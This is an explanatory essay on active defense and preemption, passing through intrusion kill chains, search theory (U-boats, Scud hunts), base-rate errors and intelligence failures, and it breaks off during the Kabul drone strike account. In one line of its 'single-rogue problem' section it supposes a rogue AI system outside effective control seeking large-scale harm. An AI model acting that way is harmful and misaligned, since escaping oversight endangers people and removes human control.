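# Active defense and preemption: when defenders act before they are attacked

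## What it means for a defender to act first

Active defense is defensive action that seeks out, disrupts or misleads an attacker instead of only blocking attacks. For example, a company's analysts may search their own network for an intruder that no alarm has detected, or police may arrest people who are still building a bomb. At the violent end, an air force may destroy enemy planes on the runway before they can take off to attack. Locks, software patches and guards at a gate are passive defenses, which work only once the attacker arrives.

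The term "active defense" comes up most often in computer security, where people use it loosely. Lachow, in *Active Cyber Defense*, found no commonly accepted definition. The Center for Cyber and Homeland Security's *Into the Gray Zone* (2016) placed it on a spectrum of proactive measures between passive defense and offense, in a definition that the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2016) quoted. That spectrum includes sanctions and indictments as well as technical measures. The news site InsideSources quoted the report's warning against using "active defense" interchangeably with "hacking back," in which a private victim, or a company working for one, enters an attacker's systems without permission.

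### The attacker's choice and its price

Active defense is a contest over initiative, the ability to choose the time, place and form of the next move and make the other side react. Attackers usually start with the initiative. A householder has to lock every window every night because a burglar needs only one unlocked window on one night. In *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, Bejtlich (2009) describes the same problem in computer security, where an intruder who exploits a single victim can compromise a whole enterprise.

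Against this stands the fact that attacks need preparation. Somebody has to find people, money, tools and a way in, and often has to rehearse. All of that takes time and leaves traces. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, three analysts at the defense company Lockheed Martin, laid out the sequence for computer intrusions in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011):

1. Reconnaissance: choosing targets, for instance by collecting email addresses from conference programs.
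2. Weaponization: packing malicious code into something harmless-looking, such as a PDF.
3. Delivery: getting it to the victim by email, website or USB stick.
4. Exploitation: triggering the code, through a software flaw or a careless click.
5. Installation: planting a program that lets the intruder come back.
6. Command and control: opening a channel from the victim's machine to a server the intruder runs.
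7. Actions on objectives: stealing, altering or destroying what the intruder came for.

The intruder must get through all seven stages, so a defender who blocks any one of them stops the attack. Bejtlich calls this the intruder's dilemma. The defender needs to notice only one sign of the intruder to start responding, and the more machines an intrusion touches, the more likely somebody is to notice. He adds that defenders see only what they can monitor, and that security teams often don't control the machines involved.

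Physical attacks have a similar preparation period. *Sequencing Terrorists' Precursor Behaviors* (Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues, 2021) used federal court records of terrorism cases in the United States from 1980 to 2016 to date the preparations for 272 completed, failed or foiled attacks. The median planning cycle lasted 108 days. Recruitment took place a median of 225 days before the attack, and surveillance of the target a median of 43 days before. Plots with no more than two known preparatory acts failed 31.5 percent of the time, while plots with six or more failed 72.1 percent of the time. Only 24 percent of the plots prepared within 20 days failed, compared with about half of the slower ones, and beyond three weeks the length of the planning hardly affected the failure rate.

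These are simple comparisons of two variables at a time, and they count only the acts that somebody discovered. An investigation that breaks up a plot also documents it, so some of the link probably exists because failed plots leave thicker court files. Groups of four or more failed less often than lone plotters (35 percent against 49). The researchers had expected the opposite, since more people should mean more leaks.

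The amount of warning defenders get varies widely. In Smith's *A Look at Terrorist Behavior* (2008), the average planning cycle was 92 days for ten international plots on American soil and 14 days for environmental extremists, and much of the preparation was not in itself a crime. Plotters also do not move neatly from stage to stage. Schuurman (2015) studied seven cases of home-grown jihadists in three Western countries and found the run-up "multipronged and chaotic".

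### Preemptive and preventive action

A preemptive strike is a strike on an enemy believed to be about to attack. The standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, which opened the Six-Day War. Israel expected a coordinated assault by its neighbors and wrecked their air forces first. A preventive strike is a strike on an enemy who is not about to attack but may become more dangerous later. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear facility, because of what Iraq might one day do with nuclear weapons. Both examples come from RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, which distinguishes the two kinds of strike by whether the attacker wants to strike before the enemy does or to fight before the enemy becomes more dangerous.

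Preemptive and preventive strikes require different knowledge. Before a preemptive strike, the enemy's weapons already exist, and the hard part is judging its intentions, since an army massing at a border may be bluffing. For a preventive strike, the defender has the difficult task of forecasting what the enemy will be able to do years from now. According to RAND, either decision depends on how certain the enemy's attack is and how much better off the defender would be for striking first. Harmful political consequences reduce the benefit of striking first. Because of them, Israel chose not to preempt Egypt in October 1973, despite the military advantage of doing so.

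Officials have often blurred the distinction between preemption and prevention. The 2002 US National Security Strategy used "preemption" for both, and the US and British governments applied the word to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which RAND classes as preventive. The foreword to a monograph by the strategist Colin Gray criticizes officials and analysts for confusing preemption, which is not controversial, with prevention, which is. International law accepts truly preemptive force as self-defense but usually rejects preventive force, so governments argue over how imminent an attack must be.

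The distinction between preemption and prevention also applies outside war. Police officers who stop a gunman on his way to a school are preempting an attack. If a counselor notices months earlier that a student has begun to talk of revenge, and steps in, that is prevention. This kind of prevention is called behavioral threat assessment, which means judging from a person's conduct whether they are moving toward violence and intervening early.

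### Where and when defenders act

Defenders can act on their own ground, on neutral ground or on the enemy's. *JP 3-12* (2018), the US military's manual for operations in computer networks, divides cyberspace into blue, gray and red. Blue is what the United States and its partners protect, red is what an adversary owns or controls, and gray is everything else. Controlling a machine means being able to direct it to the exclusion of others, so a server on which an intruder merely hides is still gray, and its owner may not know the intruder is there. The Pentagon revised the manual in December 2022, but only holders of Defense Department access cards can read the new edition, as DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines expeditionary cyberspace operations* (2023) reported.

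Cooper, Chertoff and Pillay (2026) point out in *Trump Admin Cyber Strategy Centers Private Sector in Offensive Cyber Operations* that the same technique can be lawful on the defender's network and unlawful on someone else's. Some techniques move from the defender's network to another without further action by the defender. A beacon, for example, is a hidden command inside a file that reports the file's location after a thief has copied it. The defender plants it on their own network, but it runs on the thief's machine or on one the thief has hijacked.

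The other way to sort defensive actions is by whether they come before the attacker prepares, during the preparation, or after entry. MITRE, a US research organization, similarly divides the stages of an intrusion into early ones, when defenders use proactive detection, and later ones, when they use incident response. Hutchins and colleagues divided an intrusion into seven stages and criticized conventional security for starting only after the fourth, exploitation, when the intruder's code is already running.

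| | Own ground | Neutral ground | The enemy's ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preparation | Planting decoy files for a future intruder | Screening applicants to laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens | Preventive strike on a reactor |
| During preparation | Spotting strangers who study the building or the website | Takedown: seizing or disabling the servers, domains or accounts that attackers use | Preemptive strike on airfields |
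| After entry | Threat hunting: searching one's own network for intruders that no alarm has reported | Asking a hosting company to cut off the server that steers the intrusion | Entering the intruder's own computers to disable them |

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes defend forward as the US military policy of disrupting malicious cyber activity at its source. This policy belongs mostly in the right-hand column. Actions higher in the table or further to the right can stop an attack before it does any damage, but the defender has weaker evidence about who the enemy is and what they intend, and usually needs more permission.

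### The five steps

Whatever the place and time, a defender who wants to act first has to do five things:

1. Find the threat.
2. Identify it correctly.
3. Obtain the authority to act.
4. Act effectively.
5. Avoid harming other defenders or provoking a worse attack.

Military planners use a similar sequence for hitting targets (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess). Hutchins and colleagues explain that it is called a chain because any one deficiency interrupts the whole process. A single failure therefore stops defenders as well as intruders. If a team had a 90 percent chance of completing each of the five steps, independently of the others, it would complete all five only 59 percent of the time.

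In a hypothetical case, an intruder wants to tamper with the chemical dosing at a town's waterworks. He reads the program of a trade conference, picks out an engineer who spoke there and emails her a doctored PDF. Once she opens it, her computer sends a short signal every night to a server abroad and is ready to run commands sent back.

No alarm goes off, so an analyst at the waterworks finds the signal only because she is reading through the outgoing traffic and sees the same unfamiliar address at ten past three every morning. It could have taken her a day or half a year. Mathematicians have a formula for the odds of finding an intruder, based on how many people search, how much they must search and how long the intruder stays.

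She now has to work out whether the program is malicious. Pump manufacturers install maintenance software that also sends them data at night. If this were such a program, her discovery would be a false positive, meaning a harmless person, system or activity wrongly judged to be a threat. She checks with the manufacturer and learns that the program is not theirs. The address it contacts belongs to a dental clinic. The dentists have done nothing wrong, but the intruder has hijacked their server and sends his orders through it.

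The waterworks can do much as it likes on its own machines, but not on the clinic's server. Cooper and colleagues note that US law criminalizes access to a computer without authorization, and that no federal framework allows private companies to mount such operations on their own. The analyst therefore needs the clinic's consent or help from the police. Suppose this takes nine days, during which the intruder keeps learning how the pumps work.

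If the defender unplugs only the engineer's computer, and the intruder has set up a second way in through the billing office, he is still inside and now knows that somebody is after him. She has to find every foothold before she acts, then close them all in one night.

Even a clean eviction can do damage elsewhere. Detectives in another country may have been watching the clinic's server for weeks to learn who pays the intruder, and if it goes offline they can no longer trace him through it. *JP 3-12* warns that enemies, allies, neutral parties and other government agencies may all be using the same piece of cyberspace at once, and that two sides can occupy it without knowing of each other. The remedy is deconfliction, which means checking planned operations against each other so that defenders do not harm one another's work. The intruder may also notice the preparations and do his damage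 that same evening, before he loses the chance. If a foreign government backs him, it may send someone more skilled.

### The single-rogue problem

Against most threats, a defender succeeds by stopping most attacks. Police who prevent 99 out of 100 bombings, for example, prevent nearly all of the harm. But stopping most attacks is not enough if a single success would cause a catastrophe. The concern then is a rogue actor, meaning a person, small group or AI system outside effective control that seeks to do large-scale harm.

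If defenders stop each attempt with probability *p*, independently of the others, they stop all *n* attempts with probability *pⁿ*. With a 99 percent chance of stopping each of 100 attempts, they have a 37 percent chance of stopping them all, so at least one rogue probably gets through. To reduce the chance of any success to 1 percent, they would need about a 99.99 percent chance of stopping each attempt. Real attempts are not independent, which can hurt or help the defenders. A blind spot that lets one rogue through may let through everyone who uses the same method, while a capture may lead investigators to others.

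The philosopher Nick Bostrom explored the problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) with two imaginary technologies. The first lets five semi-skilled people build one bulky nuclear device in a year. Bostrom thinks most cities would survive in that world. The second lets the same five people make, in the same time, a biological agent that kills billions when released at a single point. He expects civilization in that world to fall within a few years unless states become far better at preventing such projects. He calls the people who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual", and finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million. That is over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion, though far fewer would have the skill. Threats of punishment would not deter them. Bostrom leaves open whether any technology will ever give so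 few people such power.

Part of the case for the defender is also weaker against a rogue who needs to succeed only once, because that rogue may never have made an earlier attempt for defenders to learn from. Hutchins and colleagues argued that persistent intruders have no inherent advantage, because they attack repeatedly and reuse their tools, so each failed attempt teaches defenders how to block the next.

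According to Bostrom, whether anyone could intercept such a person depends on how long the preparation takes, how visible it is, and whether an observer can tell it apart from activities nobody wants to forbid. The last condition may be the hardest to meet, because five people growing microbes in a rented laboratory for a year look much like a small biotechnology company.

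## How many searchers it takes to find a hidden enemy

Finding the threat is the first of the five steps and has the best-developed mathematics. Bernard Koopman, an American mathematician, worked out the basic formula during the Second World War, when the US Navy needed to find German submarines in the open ocean. The formula gives the probability that a group of searchers will find something hidden in a given area within a given time.

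### The random-search formula

An aircraft looking for a submarine flies at speed *v* and clears a strip of sea of width *W*, which analysts call the sweep width. Lookouts miss some submarines close by and spot others far away, so *W* is defined as the width of the strip in which a perfect searcher would find as many submarines as the lookouts do. In *t* hours the aircraft clears an area of *Wvt*, and *n* aircraft clear *n* times as much.

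If the aircraft never covered the same water twice, their chance of finding a submarine hidden somewhere in an area *A* would be *nWvt/A*, until they had covered everything. Koopman made the gloomier assumption that nobody coordinates the search. McCue (1990), in *U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay*, explains the calculation with an image he takes from the analyst Alan Washburn. The searchers cut the area they can clear into confetti and throw it over the sea. With *k* pieces, each has a chance of *nWvt/kA* of landing on the submarine, and the chance that all of them miss is (1 − *nWvt/kA*) multiplied by itself *k* times. As the pieces become smaller and more numerous, that product approaches exp(−*nWvt/A*), so the chance of finding the submarine is:

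P = 1 − exp(−nWvt/A)

Solved for the number of searchers, this becomes:

n = (A / Wvt) × ln(1 / (1 − P))

Suppose the enemy is hiding somewhere in an area of 10,000 square kilometers. Each searcher has a sweep width of 2 kilometers and moves at 50 kilometers an hour, so it can cover 2,400 square kilometers in the 24 hours available.

| Searchers | Chance of success, random search | Chance of success, no overlap |
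|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 24% |
| 5 | 70% | 100% |
| 10 | 91% | 100% |
| 20 | 99.2% | 100% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 100% |

Returns diminish quickly, with the first searcher adding 21 percentage points, the tenth 2.5 and the twentieth 0.2, because later searchers mostly cover ground that others have already searched. But each tenfold cut in the chance of failure takes a little under ten more searchers. A defender who needs a 99.99 percent chance of stopping each attempt, as in the earlier example of the hundred rogues, would need 39 searchers, which is feasible if the assumptions hold.

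Where the extra searchers go also matters. Koopman calculated that adding a second lookout at the same aircraft window multiplies the sweep width by only the square root of two, about 1.4, because each lookout alone would have seen most of the nearby submarines.

The formula multiplies the number of searchers by the time available, so if an enemy needs half as long to prepare, the defender needs twice as many searchers. Uncertainty about the deadline increases the number far more. Suppose preparation times average 24 hours but follow an exponential distribution, so some enemies are ready within an hour and others take days. Ten searchers, who need ten hours on average to find their target, then get there first with probability 24/(24 + 10), or 71 percent. Reaching 99 percent takes 413 searchers, compared with 20 if every enemy took exactly 24 hours. Nearly all the extra searchers are needed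 to catch the few enemies who are ready almost at once. The terrorism cases that Smith and colleagues studied fit this pattern, since the quickest plots failed least often.

### Likely places, moving targets

Searchers usually think some hiding places are more likely than others, and Lawrence Stone's textbook *Theory of Optimal Search* (1975) covers how to divide the effort among them. Under Koopman's formula, the best plan is to start with the area where the target is most likely to be, per square kilometer. Once unsuccessful searching has lowered that probability to the level of the next most likely area, the searchers should search both.

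Suppose the enemy in the worked example has an 80 percent chance of being in the northern half of the area. If the defender has only two searchers, both should stay in the north all day, which gives them a 49 percent chance of success, compared with 38 percent if they spread out evenly. Ten searchers should spend 64 percent of their time in the north, but this raises their chance of success only to 93 percent, from 91 percent with an even spread. Intelligence about where to look therefore helps most when the defender is short of searchers. Relying on it is also risky, because two searchers who stay in the north will never find an enemy in the south.

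An enemy who can guess this plan will go south. In *The Theory of Search Games and Rendezvous* (2003), Steve Alpern and Shmuel Gal treat search as a game in which a searcher and a hider, who may be able to move, try to outguess each other. A lone searcher in the worked example needs 100 hours to sweep the whole area in order, and will find a stationary hider after 50 hours on average. If the hider can slip back into ground already searched, earlier sweeps no longer rule out any ground and the average rises to 100 hours, exactly what Koopman's formula gives. Gal proved that in a large area neither side can improve on this by much. Assuming random search is therefore about right for an enemy who keeps moving, even though it looks pessimistic.

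Some hiders pick the safest place or time, and the searcher's best answer is to make every choice equally dangerous. Allied analysts applied this idea to U-boats (German submarines), which had to surface by day or night to recharge their batteries. According to McCue's reconstruction, in December 1942 the aircraft had a sweep width of 6 miles in daylight and 3.2 miles in the dark, with about eight hours of daylight. To make an hour on the surface equally risky at any time, the aircraft should have done 79 percent of their flying at night, even though they searched less effectively then. Any other split would have given the U-boats a safer time to surface. The method depends on knowing both sweep widths accurately and on having aircraft that can search by day or night. In the summer of 1942, only a few carried equipment for searching at night.

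### Blind spots that every searcher shares

Koopman's formula assumes that enough searching will eventually find anything. McCue notes an obvious limit, which is that no number of extra observers in an airplane will spot a submarine beyond the horizon. If a share *b* of the hiding places is invisible to every searcher, the formula becomes:

P = (1 − b) × (1 − exp(−nWvt/A))

*P* cannot exceed 1 − *b*, however many searchers there are. With *b* at 0.2, the 20 searchers' chance falls from 99 percent to 79 percent, and a thousand more searchers would add less than one percentage point.

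Using different search methods can help when adding more searchers doesn't. Suppose ten of the 20 searchers use radar and ten use infrared cameras, and each method has blind spots covering a fifth of the hiding places, independently of the other. Their chance of success rises from 79 to 93 percent. If all 20 had separate, unrelated blind spots, it would be 98 percent. Independence is hard to achieve because a hider who knows both methods will look for a place that defeats both, such as a concrete shelter.

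### Submarines in the Bay of Biscay

U-boats based in occupied France had to cross the Bay of Biscay to reach the Atlantic convoys, and again to get home. Allied aircraft hunted them there from 1941 to 1944. McCue's monthly figures for January 1942 to January 1944 add up to 104,080 flying hours, 670 sightings and 44 submarines sunk, or one sighting for every 155 hours and one sinking for every 15 sightings. The war diary of the German admiral Karl Dönitz, which McCue used, records about 1,850 crossings in that time, so the aircraft sank a submarine on about 2.4 percent of them.

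The effort was still worthwhile. McCue estimates that the Allies spent about 78,000 man-hours, including maintenance, for each submarine they sank, while the Germans needed at least 250,000 to build one. Results also improved over time. In July 1943, the best month, aircraft flew 8,700 hours, made 81 sightings and sank 13 submarines in 77 crossings. If the sightings were spread randomly across the crossings, Koopman's formula implies that aircraft saw the submarine at least once in 65 percent of them. At that month's loss rate, a U-boat that had to cross twice on each patrol had nearly a one-in-three chance of being sunk.

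Dönitz responded by ordering his captains to stay submerged as much as possible, recalling some boats and sending others along the Spanish coast. In August the Allies flew 7,000 hours and made seven sightings. Fewer submarines were crossing, but even after adjusting for that, the Allies made only a fifth as many sightings per hour of flying as in July.

No aircraft could detect a submerged boat, but boats had to surface to recharge their batteries. Crossing the Bay took 30 hours on the surface. A captain who dived as much as he could took 125 hours and still had to spend 13 of them on the surface. That cut his exposure by more than half, but his boat spent four times as long in the Bay, time it could have spent among the convoys.

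Each side also kept changing the other's odds with new equipment. British radar and searchlights made night searches possible in mid-1942. The Germans answered with Metox, a receiver that picked up the radar from as far as 15 miles away and gave their boats time to dive. Early in 1943 the British brought in radar on a shorter wavelength that Metox could not detect. For months the Germans wrongly suspected infrared detectors and then Metox's own emissions, an error that a British prisoner encouraged with a made-up story. In early August, Dönitz told his boats to stop using Metox. A working receiver for the new radar, an improved version of a set named Naxos, did not reach the fleet until that autumn.

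McCue tested the theory by using the ranges of both sides' equipment to calculate how much the aircraft should have found. His results are close to the real ones, though he overstates the early effect of Metox because he assumes that every boat got it at once. For Naxos he used another of Koopman's formulas, for a searcher whose target may see him first. It predicts that the aircraft would make 32 percent of the sightings they would have made without Naxos. Wartime analysts had put the real figure at 31 percent, or 46 sightings out of an expected 149. The close match is probably partly luck. McCue gave Naxos a range of 15 miles, but German prisoners reported eight to ten, perhaps for an earlier version. Those ranges would have given a prediction of about 50 percent.

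The aircraft were even more effective when their crews knew where to go. For the second half of 1942, wartime analysts estimated that 100 flights over the Bay saved about five merchant ships, 100 flights escorting convoys chosen without warning of U-boats saved three, and 100 flights sent to convoys that U-boats were known to be threatening saved 30.

### Scud missiles in Iraq

The hunt for Iraq's mobile missiles in the 1991 Gulf War should have been easier by these measures. Iraq was firing Scuds, inaccurate ballistic missiles of Soviet design, at Israel and Saudi Arabia from large trucks. The trucks that fired at Israel were hiding in western Iraq, which covers about 29,000 square miles, less than a quarter of the Bay of Biscay's 130,000. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* counts 2,493 sorties (single flights by one aircraft) against Scud targets in six weeks, or nearly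 60 a day, compared with about 12 a day over the Bay. Some of them went to factories, fixed launch sites and a second launch area in the south, but there were still far more sorties per square mile than the U-boats had ever faced.

The Gulf War Air Power Survey, the Pentagon's postwar study of the air campaign, could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any mobile launchers. Frontline's *weapons* page quotes its summary, by Thomas Keaney and Eliot Cohen. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers, and special forces reported about 20 more. Most or all of what they hit was probably decoys, tanker trucks and other objects that looked like launchers on radar and infrared.

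| | Bay of Biscay, January 1942 to January 1944 | Iraq, January and February 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Sorties | About 9,000 | 2,493 |
| Sightings | 670 submarines | 42 missile launches |
| Confirmed kills | 44 | None by airplanes |
| Time in the open | 13 to 30 hours per crossing | Under half an hour to set up and fire |

Launches were easy to notice. More than 80 percent took place at night, and a British soldier said he could see the fireball from 30 miles away. Crews of strike aircraft saw a launch on 42 occasions, but they found the target well enough to release weapons on only eight of them.

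One reason is that the launchers were in the open only briefly. Soviet crews took up to 90 minutes to set up and fire, and Allied planners did not know that the Iraqis had cut this to less than 30. *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets*, a RAND study, describes how the Iraqi crews then drove to hiding places chosen in advance, such as culverts, highway underpasses and hardened shelters at air bases. With half an hour instead of 24 hours, the searchers in the worked example would need 461 people instead of 10 for a 90 percent chance of success.

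Arriving late is nearly as bad. A truck that leaves its launch site at 48 kilometers an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 200 square kilometers after ten minutes, and about 5,000 square kilometers after 50 minutes. At least 50 minutes usually passed between a British ground team's report of a target and the arrival of the bombs.

The launchers in Iraq could also hide among ordinary trucks, which had nearly the same radar and infrared signatures. All the aircraft relied on those signatures, so sending more aircraft did not help distinguish launchers from trucks. *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets* (Vick, Moore and colleagues, 2002) concludes from Iraq and Kosovo that hiding in civilian traffic, towns and woods works, particularly for long-range mobile missiles. In the Bay of Biscay, by contrast, little else looked like a submarine. The Germans floated radar decoys from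 balloons, but they failed, McCue thinks, because a pilot lost little by going to look.

British and American special forces also searched on the ground with night-vision equipment, but there were few of them, and fog, sandstorms and flat terrain without landmarks slowed them down. One British patrol was horrified by how little ground it had covered in a night.

Defenders of the hunt argued that it at least kept the launch crews on the run. Iraq's launch rate fell from 4.7 missiles a day in the first week (33 in total) to 1.5 a day over the remaining 36 days (55 in total). But the rate rose again in the last week, and it fell about as much in the south, where no special forces were operating, as in the west, where they were. This suggests that the ground teams did not cause the decline, though the air patrols, which covered both regions, could have. The hunt did succeed politically. Israel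 had threatened to send its own forces into Iraq, which might have driven the Arab states out of the coalition. The RAND study credits the commitment of elite troops and the best aircraft with persuading Israel to stay out.

Success also required less in the Bay than in Iraq. In the Bay the Allies were wearing down a fleet, and a U-boat that slipped past them would have to come back through the same water within a couple of months, so every improvement in the odds added up over hundreds of crossings. In Iraq the coalition needed to stop nearly all of the missiles, because a single one that caused enough casualties might have brought Israel into the war.

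### When the area is a computer network

The formula also works for a computer network if *A* is the number of machines and *Wv* is the number one searcher can check in an hour. With the figures from the worked example, the network has 10,000 machines and a program checks 100 an hour. Unlike aircraft in 1943, copies of the program can reliably share a list of what they have already searched, so they don't check any machine twice, and five of them cover the network in a day.

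More copies add little expense. With 10,000 copies, one for each machine, the whole check takes 36 seconds, and an intruder has hardly any time to move back to a machine that a copy has already cleared. Security teams measure dwell time, the number of days between an intruder's entry and detection. In principle, copying could cut it to almost nothing.

But copies of the same program have the same blind spots. If the program can't recognize the intruder's code on a fifth of the machines, or can't access them, 10,000 copies have the same 80 percent chance of finding the intruder as five copies. Two programs with unrelated blind spots of that size would have a 96 percent chance, and three would have a 99 percent chance. However, programs that learned from the same examples of past attacks are likely to miss the same new attack.

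A hider also learns faster on a network. German engineers could examine an Allied bomber's radar only after the bomber crashed, but an intruder can often buy the same security software his victim uses and test his methods against it on his own computers until it no longer detects him. If his program can copy itself, the defenders also have to find every copy.

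## Why defenders strike the wrong target

Koopman's formula doesn't account for harmless things that searchers may mistake for an enemy. Aircrews hunting Scuds in Iraq probably made this mistake. Identifying the threat correctly is the second of the defender's five steps, and it becomes harder as real threats become rarer.

### The arithmetic of rare threats

Suppose that ten people in a population of one million are planning attacks. A test catches 99 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. It flags about 10 attackers and 1,000 innocent people, so only about one in 100 of the people flagged is planning an attack. This happens because the base rate, the share of real threats among everything the defender examines, is so low.

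A second test with the same accuracy helps enormously if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first:

| | Attackers | Innocent people | Share guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by one test | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Flagged by two tests with independent errors | 9.8 | 1 | 91% |
| Flagged by two tests, the second repeating a tenth of the first's false positives | 9.8 | 101 | 9% |
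| Flagged by two tests with the same errors | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |

An attacker is 990 times as likely as an innocent person to test positive, so a positive result multiplies the odds of guilt by 990, from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100. Evidence that is equally common among attackers and innocent people leaves the odds unchanged, however suspicious it looks. The same arithmetic limits risk scores used to predict which individuals will turn violent.

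*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this reasoning to computer security. Axelsson imagined an office whose computers log 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector catches both and wrongly flags one event in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one event in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day and only 2 percent of all alarms are real. The share of intrusions caught matters much less. At the lower false-alarm rate, 58 percent of alarms are still real even if the detector catches only 70 percent of intrusions. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits a detector's performance. Studies of power stations and paper mills led him to think that most operators would lose faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time.

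*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning*, a 2022 paper on detecting malicious commands, describes a detector that produced far more false positives than its developers expected. They preferred having analysts sift through the alarms to using a stricter detector, which would miss more attacks. That choice is sensible when a false alarm takes an analyst ten minutes to check, but a mistaken missile strike does far more harm.

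### When uncertain evidence justifies a strike

Let *p* be the probability that the target is a real threat, *C* the harm of hitting an innocent target and *L* the harm that hitting a real one would avert. Striking causes an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*C*, and holding back causes an expected harm of *pL*. Striking is therefore better when:

p > C / (C + L)

If a mistaken strike would do as much harm as a real attack, the defender should strike only if the target is more likely than not to be a real attacker. If the attack would do nine times as much harm as the mistake, a 10 percent chance is enough. If the mistake would kill one person and the attack would kill 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.1 percent.

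After the September 11 attacks in 2001, US Vice President Dick Cheney argued that even a one percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon called for the same response as a certainty. The journalist Ron Suskind reported the remark in 2006 and named it the one percent doctrine. The formula gives a threshold of one percent when *L* is 99 times *C*, and a nuclear explosion in a city could easily do 99 times as much harm as a mistaken raid.

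But the rule leads to absurd results when *L* is large enough. If each of the ten attackers in the example could kill more than 100,000 people, the threshold would fall below the base rate, and the defender could justify killing the entire population without testing anyone.

The rule goes wrong here because it allows only two choices, striking now or never. Suppose each attacker would kill 1,000 people. Striking all 1,010 suspects after the first test would kill 1,000 innocent people. Giving the suspects the second, independent test first would reduce that to one, but the test would miss about a tenth of an attacker on average, leading to 99 more deaths. The total would be 100 deaths instead of 1,000, so testing again is better unless each attacker has more than about a 9 percent chance of striking before the result comes back. In computer security, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security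 Breaches* proposes a similar waiting-time policy, because acting on every alarm is too costly and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless.

Defenders can also reduce *C* by choosing an action they can undo. Weak evidence can justify disconnecting a suspicious computer for an hour, or questioning a suspect and letting him go, because either does little harm if the suspicion is false.

*C* should also include any retaliation or war that follows a mistaken strike, and *L* should include only the harm that the strike would prevent. The rule works only if defenders estimate *p* honestly, which they often fail to do under pressure.

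### The Al-Shifa factory

On August 20, 1998, thirteen days after al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. US officials said the factory was making EMPTA, a chemical used to produce the nerve gas VX. Rouhi (1999) reported in *Analytical credibility* that the physical evidence the officials cited was a soil sample from near the plant, and that they released no details of the analysis.

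The weak step was inferring what was going on inside the building from one positive test. That inference held only if the sample came from the right place, the laboratory identified the chemical correctly, and the chemical came from the factory. The officials themselves said the analysis took place about a month before the attack, which may have left time to collect a second sample or ask another laboratory.

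Doubts became public within days. Engineers denied that the plant could have made VX, and the German ambassador said it produced only medicines. In 1999 the US government unfroze the owner's bank accounts after he sued. Officials continued to stand by the soil sample, so although the strike was probably a mistake, this has not been proven.

### Iraq's weapons programs

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies jointly judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program and already had biological weapons. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for such weapons after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had not tried to restore its nuclear program after 1991 and found no direct evidence of plans for a new biological weapons program after 1996. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005),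 often called the Robb-Silberman report, judged the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all of their prewar assessments.

The analysts had good reason to suspect at first that Iraq was hiding weapons again, because they had learned after the 1991 Gulf War that it had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than almost anyone expected. According to the commission, this suspicion gradually became a presumption, and analysts began to demand evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons.

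Their treatment of some aluminum tubes shows how this worked. In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength tubes, and the CIA concluded that they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The tubes had the same material and exact dimensions as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Experts at the US Department of Energy thought rockets the likelier use, though army specialists disagreed. The CIA emphasized that everyone agreed the tubes *could* work in a centrifuge. But the tubes were evidence of enrichment only to the extent that Iraq was more likely to buy such tubes for centrifuges than for rockets. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. Iraq would have said this whether or not it was true, so its answer should hardly have changed their estimate. The Survey Group later concluded that rocket production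 best explained the tubes.

The biological weapons estimate relied mainly on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. He told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making germs in mobile laboratories, and US military intelligence passed on almost 100 of his reports without trying to check whether he was reliable. Three other sources, with one report each, seemed to confirm his story. One later recanted. US intelligence had identified another as a fabricator in May 2002, but nobody withdrew his report, and it went into the October estimate. The commission noted a similar problem in the president's daily briefings, where repeated reports from one source looked like growing confirmation even though, like repeated results from the same test, they were not independent.

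Some officials had doubts before the war. An American who met Curveball in May 2000 noticed that he had a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the foreign intelligence service had said he spoke none. Such concerns never reached Secretary of State Colin Powell, who used Curveball's story at the United Nations in February 2003. The agencies' errors became clear only after the invasion, when investigators could search the sites. Two captured trailers that the CIA had taken for germ laboratories were actually for making hydrogen. In May 2004, the agency formally declared Curveball's reports fabricated.

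The commission blamed poor analysis and a shortage of information, and found no evidence that political pressure had changed the assessments. In a commentary, the Carnegie Endowment (2005) argued that this did not settle the matter, because the public still could not tell whether too much White House pressure had caused the problem.

### The Kabul drone strike

On August 29, 2021, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla about three kilometers from Kabul airport. Three days earlier, an attack at the airport had killed 13 American troops and more than 100 civilians. The missile killed ten civilians, including seven children and the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organization.

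General Kenneth McKenzie, the regional commander, explained the decision in a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, his forces had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats, including repeated references to a white Corolla. That morning Ahmadi's Corolla stopped at a compound that McKenzie's forces associated with the local branch of Islamic State, and they followed the car for eight hours.

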